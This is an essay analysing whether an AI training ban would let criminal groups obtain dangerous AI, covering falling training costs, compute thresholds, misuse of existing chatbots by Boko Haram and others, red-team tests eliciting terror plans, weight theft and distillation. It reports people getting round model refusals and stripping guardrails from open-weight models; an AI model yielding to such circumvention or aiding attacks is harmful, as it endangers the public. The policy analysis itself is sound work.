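*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

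The algorithmic gain isn't necessarily seven times larger now, because loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, and the loss figures alone don't separate the two causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used its spare computing power. If so, part of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once.

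Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it omits reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all the improvement between them came from later stages. He also reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

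If gw is right, companies could have a large stock of methods they had never used at full scale when a ban began. Two years of progress at a threefold yearly gain would cut the cost of a run to a ninth. If those methods leaked after the ban began, the cost of the $700 million run would fall to about $78 million almost at once, and restrictions on new research would not prevent the drop.

### The price of using a model

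Epoch AI has found that the price of getting a fixed level of performance from already trained AI models falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These much larger figures often appear in discussions of falling AI costs, but they don't belong in the formula because they don't measure the cost of training. Even the lowest would wrongly bring the $10 million run forward to less than two years from now.

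The cost of training a model can rise while the cost of using it falls. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han mention frontier models trained on up to 100 times the usual optimal amount of data for their size. A criminal who downloads the finished model benefits from the developer's extra spending, but one who wants to train an equally compact model has to pay for the extra training.

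### Testing PauseAI's decade

Nobody knows what an AGI would cost, but the formula can test PauseAI's ten-year delay using only the ratio of a large company's cost to the criminal group's budget.

At the recent rates, costs fall about 1.4 million-fold in ten years, so a group with $10 million would have to wait that long only if the company's run cost $14 trillion. At the slower rates, costs fall 103-fold in ten years, so the group would have to wait that long if the run cost about $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in the company's cost adds 1.6 years to the wait at the recent rates and five years at the slower ones.

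The group also needs chips, and cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the number of H100-equivalents that a run takes. The largest known run needs 146,000 of them to finish in 100 days, while criminals under a ban could probably get hundreds and perhaps a few thousand. The waiting times would be:

| H100-equivalents the group can get | Algorithmic gain of 3 | Algorithmic gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 3.6 years | 9.6 years |
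| 290 | 5.7 years | 15 years |

PauseAI's figure is therefore about right, or even cautious, if a ban slows research as much as MIRI's staff assume. If a ban restricts chips but lets research continue at its recent pace, a decade is probably too long, and four to six years would be a better guess for a model that cost as much as today's largest. Problems with recruitment or secrecy could lengthen any of these times, and an AGI that cost much more than today's largest models would lengthen them too.

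### A frontier that moves and one that stops

If the leading companies keep scaling up, a group that in three years can afford to train today's best model will have an outdated one. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, and together they equal a 15-fold annual increase in compute. A group with a fixed budget gets only a 4.1-fold annual gain, from cheaper chips and better methods.

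When the group trained a model equal to the largest of 2026, it would be three years behind the leaders, who would be using 125 times as much compute as in 2026, with methods 27 times as efficient. It would fall almost half a year further behind every year, so after ten years it would be more than six years behind.

Leading AI developers can't keep increasing their spending on training this quickly forever. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is that investment in the largest training runs will grow by only 20% a year after 2030. A group with a fixed budget would still fall behind, but much more slowly.

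Under a complete freeze, the companies make no progress while the group's money buys more each year. At the slower rates, the group with $10 million matches the old frontier after nine years. If it continued, it would pass every company that obeyed the law. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, suggests that better methods may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones, which could shorten the wait.

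A freeze also makes slow training more attractive. Rahman estimates that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at the recent rates, which include rapid growth in spending, and 740 days under his assumptions for a ban. A group that trained for the full 740 days would need less than a fifth as many chips as one that trained for four and a half months.

Criminals would probably not be the first to train a model more capable than those that existed when the ban began. At the slower rates of cost decline, a secret project with 100 times a cartel's budget could train the same model ten years before the cartel. Such a project would most likely belong to a government. A cartel could lead the world in AI only if the ban held back companies and hostile states for many years and then failed to stop a much poorer group.

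The group would also need access to the research that lowers the cost. Under MIRI's draft, new methods would come mainly from people breaking the law, who might not share them. A group working alone could have a yearly gain far below 1.5, although small experiments can still produce useful methods. Under Plan A's eventual ceiling, outsiders could use everyone's published research to try to reach a fixed target.

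### Lowering the thresholds

Supporters of a ban can reply that governments don't have to leave the limits where they are. If better methods let a run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more dangerous model each year, governments can lower the limit each year:

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ a^t

The hardware gain doesn't appear here because the threshold counts operations, not dollars. Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument about monitoring. At a threefold yearly gain, training that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later, so inspectors must widen their search over time or start with a wide one. The low limits in MIRI's draft are an example of starting wide.

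But lower limits affect more people. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents mostly concerns companies and well-funded laboratories. To keep the same capability equally far out of reach, governments would have to reduce it on roughly this schedule:

| Change in the limit | Algorithmic gain of 3 | Algorithmic gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 H100s to one | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |
| From 16 H100s to one fast gaming card (about a fifth of an H100) | 4 years | 11 years |
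| From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP per run | 4.2 years | 11 years |

The last row would reduce the upper limit in MIRI's draft to the level below which training is now unrestricted under the draft. Epoch AI's count of existing models gives some idea of how many developers this would affect. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, a tenth of MIRI's upper limit. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP had come out three months earlier.

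Laws that regulate AI without banning it create pressure to raise compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and more models pass that level every year. Epoch AI says that regulators will have to cope with the growing number or raise the threshold. A regulator that wants to check only the most advanced models can reasonably raise it, but a ban meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its threshold over time.

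Lowering a limit on chips is also harder than setting one. A university or film studio that had bought eight H100s legally would have to register them, sell them or hand them over. If the limit covered gaming cards, the police would be looking for hardware found in tens of millions of homes. Public support could fail well before that, and if many people ignored the rule, the few who were dangerous would be harder to identify.

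Restricting research would let governments lower the limits more slowly. They would also have more time because some methods help only in large runs. If small runs improved by a factor of only 1.6 a year, the limit would take almost six years to fall from 16 H100s to one, compared with two and a half years at a factor of 3. But restrictions on research have to cover data as well as methods, since better data accounted for most of the gain that Patel and Han measured. Many lawful businesses select good text as part of their ordinary work, so inspectors would find it hard to tell which of that work was helping someone train a forbidden model.

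## Misusing models that already exist

Waiting for training costs to fall makes sense only for a group that needs a model it can't get any other way. Anyone who wants help with fraud, hacking or an attack can use a model that a company has already trained. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe criminals and armed groups doing this.

### What each route costs

The cheapest way to misuse an existing model is through an account with a commercial service. A consumer subscription costs about $20 a month, and the plans with the highest usage limits cost around $200. The customer gets one of the best models on sale, but its safeguards block some requests, and the company can check what the customer asks and close the account.

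A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't have to deal with an AI company and can remove the model's guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The main expense is hardware. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which fill 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could just about run Ergo. At $2.74 an hour per H100, the cluster would cost about $1,050 a day to rent, or $384,000 a year. Smaller open-weight models need only one server, or even a good laptop, but they are less capable.

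Fine-tuning adds little to the bill. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its weights for each word it processes, and training takes roughly six operations per weight used. Fine-tuning it on 100 million words would therefore take:

6 × 55 × 10^9 × 10^8 ≈ 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 23 chip-hours, or $64. Even if the work ran at a tenth of the usual efficiency and took ten attempts, the computing would cost about $6,400. Collecting the examples and paying someone to do the work would probably cost more than that.

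| Route | Rough cost | Who could refuse or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial subscription | $20–200 a month | The AI company |
| Open-weight model on 16 rented H100s | $384,000 a year | The owner of the chips |
| Open-weight model on two servers that the group buys | $900,000 once | The seller, or inspectors who find the site |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Up to several thousand dollars for computing | The same people as for running it |
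| New project built around a 10^24 FLOP run | $11–28 million | Chip sellers, staff and inspectors |
| New project built around the largest known run | $6–14 billion | Chip sellers, staff, inspectors and satellites |

A single job can cost much less than a year's rent. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), published by Epoch AI, describes a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so this was easier than discovering new ones, but the fixes hadn't yet reached users.

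### How far open models are behind

The best open-weight models are months behind the commercial ones rather than years, which makes the open-weight route matter more. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Another open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

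The gap has widened and narrowed without closing. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Open models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 comparison for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put slightly older open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has since widened.

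All these numbers depend on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for every model since 2023, because each benchmark suits the period when it was made. They say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its good scores, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months on longer tasks.

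Before a ban, a criminal who wants today's best commercial model without its safeguards has to wait perhaps three to seven months until a comparable one can be downloaded. No group in the earlier comparison could train such a model that quickly, and only one could have paid for it.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI is a July 2026 study of Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Juelich (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

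The former members said both factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before attacks, commanders asked for help with planning, explosives, faulty weapons and captured military equipment they couldn't identify. During operations they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they used AI to review what had gone wrong. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that this continued throughout 2024 and until at least mid-2025.

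Foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, taught selected commanders to use the tools. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and explained how to get round refusals. Juelich thinks AI skills are spreading between jihadist groups the same way as knowledge of weapons and drones.

Each faction also set up its own AI unit. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the unit and got answers back. A former commander told Juelich about one unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered room, according to *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. If all 23 had $200-a-month subscriptions, the unit would have spent about $55,000 a year, a little more than the price of one installed H100.

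Juelich does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks the group couldn't otherwise have carried out, but interviewees described practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and that AI had helped it learn that sending 20 was sometimes better. Armies already knew this, so Boko Haram could have learned it from a book or a more experienced ally, although a chatbot may have been quicker.

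The evidence is also limited to what former members remember, without records of their conversations with the chatbots, and some of them might exaggerate the importance of their own work. But members of two warring factions gave similar accounts, which makes invention less likely. The study covers older models, so it can't show whether the same people could get past the safeguards on the models of late 2026.

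The group used AI in conventional ways, though some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons. The former members named only existing commercial tools. The group could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights but seems to have used it as an ordinary chatbot. That was sensible, because running the model on sixteen H100s would take about 22 kilowatts, which is a lot for one solar-powered room.

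Western plotters use the same services. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI between the start of 2025 and October 2026. The count doesn't measure how much the chatbots helped. Many people now use chatbots routinely, so some plotters would use one even if it made no difference.

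### Testing the safeguards

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested whether commercial and open models would help a terrorist. It gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. In some requests, the researchers openly claimed to intend mass harm. In results published in October 2026, three in five models failed the test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

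Under this strict standard, a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model that gives such an answer to one in 200 requests on average would have a 63% chance of failing over 200 requests. A company could fairly complain that this makes a careful model look the same as a careless one, but a strict standard also makes sense because a trained group that keeps trying may need only one good answer.

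In an earlier round of tests by the same nonprofit, a third of the 27 models gave answers that the testers thought would help terrorists. The second round covered about five times as many models, so the rise from a third to three-fifths doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, published the results of its covert tests in *Artificial Intelligence*. Juelich writes that GAO investigators got viable plans for attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO thought the information could help someone carry out an attack.

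A plan that investigators judge viable could still fail in practice. The investigators didn't have to find materials, avoid informers or trust accomplices, and many real plots have failed at those steps. Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had access to published science, money and years to work, but they still failed. A chatbot might have corrected some of their mistakes, but only if Asahara, the group's leader, had accepted its advice.

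### What the AI companies see criminals doing

Most documented cases of criminals misusing AI models for profit come from the AI companies' own threat reports. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. It also described someone with little technical skill who had used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200.

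OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had closed accounts belonging to scam operations that were probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The scammers used ChatGPT for routine work such as translating and writing messages. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. The company benefits from that comparison, and the number of uses is a poor measure of how much money the scams made.

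International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports findings from Google's threat researchers in September 2026. In one campaign, hackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and similar secrets in less than six hours. They organised more than 23,800 of these secrets, including keys that give access to paid AI services. Google also found that hackers linked to China had installed AI models on other people's cloud computers, which made the activity harder to detect.

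Hackers working for governments have probably gone furthest in misusing existing models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Criminals often copy such methods later, so the case may be a better guide to what ransomware gangs will do than to what they can do now.

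These reports probably miss a lot of misuse. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude, but not what someone does with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. As open models improve, skilled criminals have more reason to switch to them, and the companies' reports would then become less representative because they would cover only the people who hadn't switched.

None of the studies, tests and threat reports described here documents a criminal or terrorist group training a large model of its own. The closest examples are chatbots marketed for crime. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale in 2023 and was reportedly built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that newer products sold as WormGPT were relabelled versions of two models trained by other companies, Grok and Mistral's open-weight Mixtral.

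Criminals have misused existing models rather than training their own, but this is weaker evidence about a ban than it seems. They had no reason to train models while better ones were free, and a ban on new releases would eventually give them a reason. Their reliance on existing models does show that they would have to start from scratch.

### Stealing a model

A group that wanted something better than the open models could try to steal a closed one. Its weights are a file, so a thief with full access could easily copy them, and a leading company would already have paid for all the training. The thief would still need servers to run the copy.

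Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, defined five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each should stop. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the first level is for hobby hackers and untargeted attacks, and the fifth is for the world's best espionage agencies, which can assign more than 1,000 people to one target, including hackers, spies and specialists in tampering with hardware.

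RAND associates the third of its five levels with criminal syndicates and rogue employees. It describes this level as about ten experienced people working for several months with up to $1 million. That budget is less than a five-thousandth of the cost of a project built around the largest known training run. A successful ransomware gang could pay for the attempt out of one year's income.

A company that reaches the third level can keep such a gang out. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the new protections for its most capable models should stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but it didn't claim they would stop the most determined governments. RAND's judgement is roughly that a skilled syndicate could steal weights from a poorly protected company, but only a few states could steal them from a well-protected one. North Korea's hackers, who took $1.5 billion from Bybit, might be among the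 exceptions, groups that start out as thieves and end up with a government's resources.

One capable group could steal a frontier model and supply all the others by posting its weights online. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. But a thief who wanted an advantage over other criminals would keep a stolen model private.

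### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require a break-in. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek built R1 partly this way.

The Next Web reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Reuters then examined more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that distillation had moved from universities into commercial development, with software to automate the process and specialist workers to prepare the material.

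Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. One American official told Reuters that the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The six companies also had large research teams and thousands of chips, so their success doesn't show what a gang could do.

The computing for distillation is cheap, at least. Anthropic's earlier accusation against MiniMax concerned 13 million exchanges. If the answers averaged about 750 words and the price were $15 per million word fragments, they would cost about $195,000. Training a model like Ergo on them would take about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost $8,300 in rented computing. That is less than half the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts requiring approval. Sixteen H100s could perform the operations in about eight days,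 although training such a large model takes more memory than running it. A limit on training compute alone would therefore miss a lot of distillation.

Criminals would have other problems with distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. They would need millions of useful questions and someone who could tell good answers from bad ones. The company that runs the original model could notice so many requests and close the accounts. The original would also refuse many of the most dangerous questions, so the copy wouldn't learn the answers to them. The copy also usually ends up somewhat worse than the original, so distillation is more useful for catching up with existing models than for surpassing them.

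### What a training ban would change

A ban on large training runs wouldn't take these tools away from anyone who already has them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists at least 18 important open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026. People worldwide have copies, and inspectors couldn't find them all. Most proposals would also let commercial services continue with the same safeguards, which people could get around in the same ways as now.

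A ban can stop open models from getting better. The best one available to criminals would then stay about three months behind the last closed models before the ban, or six to seven months behind in hacking. The starting date matters a great deal because each year of delay permanently gives criminals another year's releases. If a complete ban had begun in December 2025, they would not have four of the models on Lambert's list, including GLM-5.3, which built the Firefox attacks.

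Without a ban, governments and companies have done little to slow these releases. Z.ai warned in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. A government could forbid new open releases while still allowing training. This would limit misuse nearly as much as a training ban, at least until somebody stole or leaked a closed model.

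Plan A would stop open releases after 2030 but let closed models improve for several more years. The gap between the models criminals could download and those companies were running would widen from months to years, which would make theft much more tempting. A gang that broke into a company in 2035 could steal a model it could not have trained itself. Weight security therefore matters more under Plan A than under a complete freeze, though it matters in both.

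Even under a freeze, the harm that groups could do by misusing existing models could still rise somewhat. Booz Allen argues that the risk comes from the model together with its software, tools and freedom to act. People could fine-tune an old model, distil better models into it, keep improving the software around it and run more copies as chips got cheaper. A group could also use its copies to help with an illegal training project, as described earlier.

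Defenders would also have time to improve. If the best hacking model stopped getting better, companies could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, which would leave criminals with less to attack. Companies might also keep a more capable closed model for this work. There is no similar fix for knowledge about weapons, which stays useful however many people know it.

### Which danger is greater

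Many people who work on terrorism and crime would say that misuse of existing models is the real criminal danger, and that hypothetical cartel laboratories are a distraction. Misuse is cheap and already happening, and armed groups have set up units to do it. No cartel has ever trained a frontier model, and only the richest networks could pay for one. On this view, a government with a limited number of investigators should assign them to safeguards, stolen accounts and known extremists before it has them search warehouses for servers.

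It's harder to say how much damage misuse has done. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier for extremists but not to transform terrorism overnight, and notes that AI also helps counterterrorism. On cybercrime, Stewart (2026) pointed to Epoch AI data in *The Epoch Brief* in early October, under a heading that described cyber incidents as flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June.

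That may already be out of date. Later in October, so many critical software flaws were disclosed that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the risks of AI hacking may have begun to materialise, though a disclosure is not an attack. He takes the hard work of emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from Binance, but cautions that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could help.

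Supporters of a ban mostly accept that misuse is real, but they argue that an existing model can do only limited harm. People have used it millions of times, researchers have tested it, and it hasn't escaped human control and ended the world. A far more capable new model might do so, whoever trained it. Terrorism killed about 7,500 people in 2024, according to the Global Terrorism Index. If AI doubled that number for 20 years, it would cause 150,000 extra deaths. A project with a 1 in 55,000 chance of killing everyone alive would cause the same expected number of deaths.

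People who think superintelligence is dangerous would put the risk far above 1 in 55,000, while people who think the danger is imaginary would put it below. The calculation can't settle this disagreement, but it shows why someone who considers gangs with chatbots a serious problem for the police might still worry more about one hidden training run than about a thousand such gangs.

I think the argument that misuse is bounded is mostly right for fraud and conventional attacks, but much less reassuring for biological weapons. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. If open models lag by three to six months, they would have reached the same general level by the end of that year, though perhaps not in biology. A man-made pandemic could kill millions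 without any new training run. Scher and colleagues recognised that limiting training comes too late for a model that can already do such harm just by being run. If somebody had already released such a model, governments would have to rely on controls over laboratory supplies, on vaccines and on catching the people involved.

The two views also lead to different answers to the objection that a ban would hand AI to criminals. If misuse is the main danger, criminals already have the AI in question, and a ban would at least stop them from getting something better for free. If the main danger is a new, stronger model, the companies and governments with the most chips are most likely to build it. A ban would have to restrain them first, and cartels would be a much lower priority.
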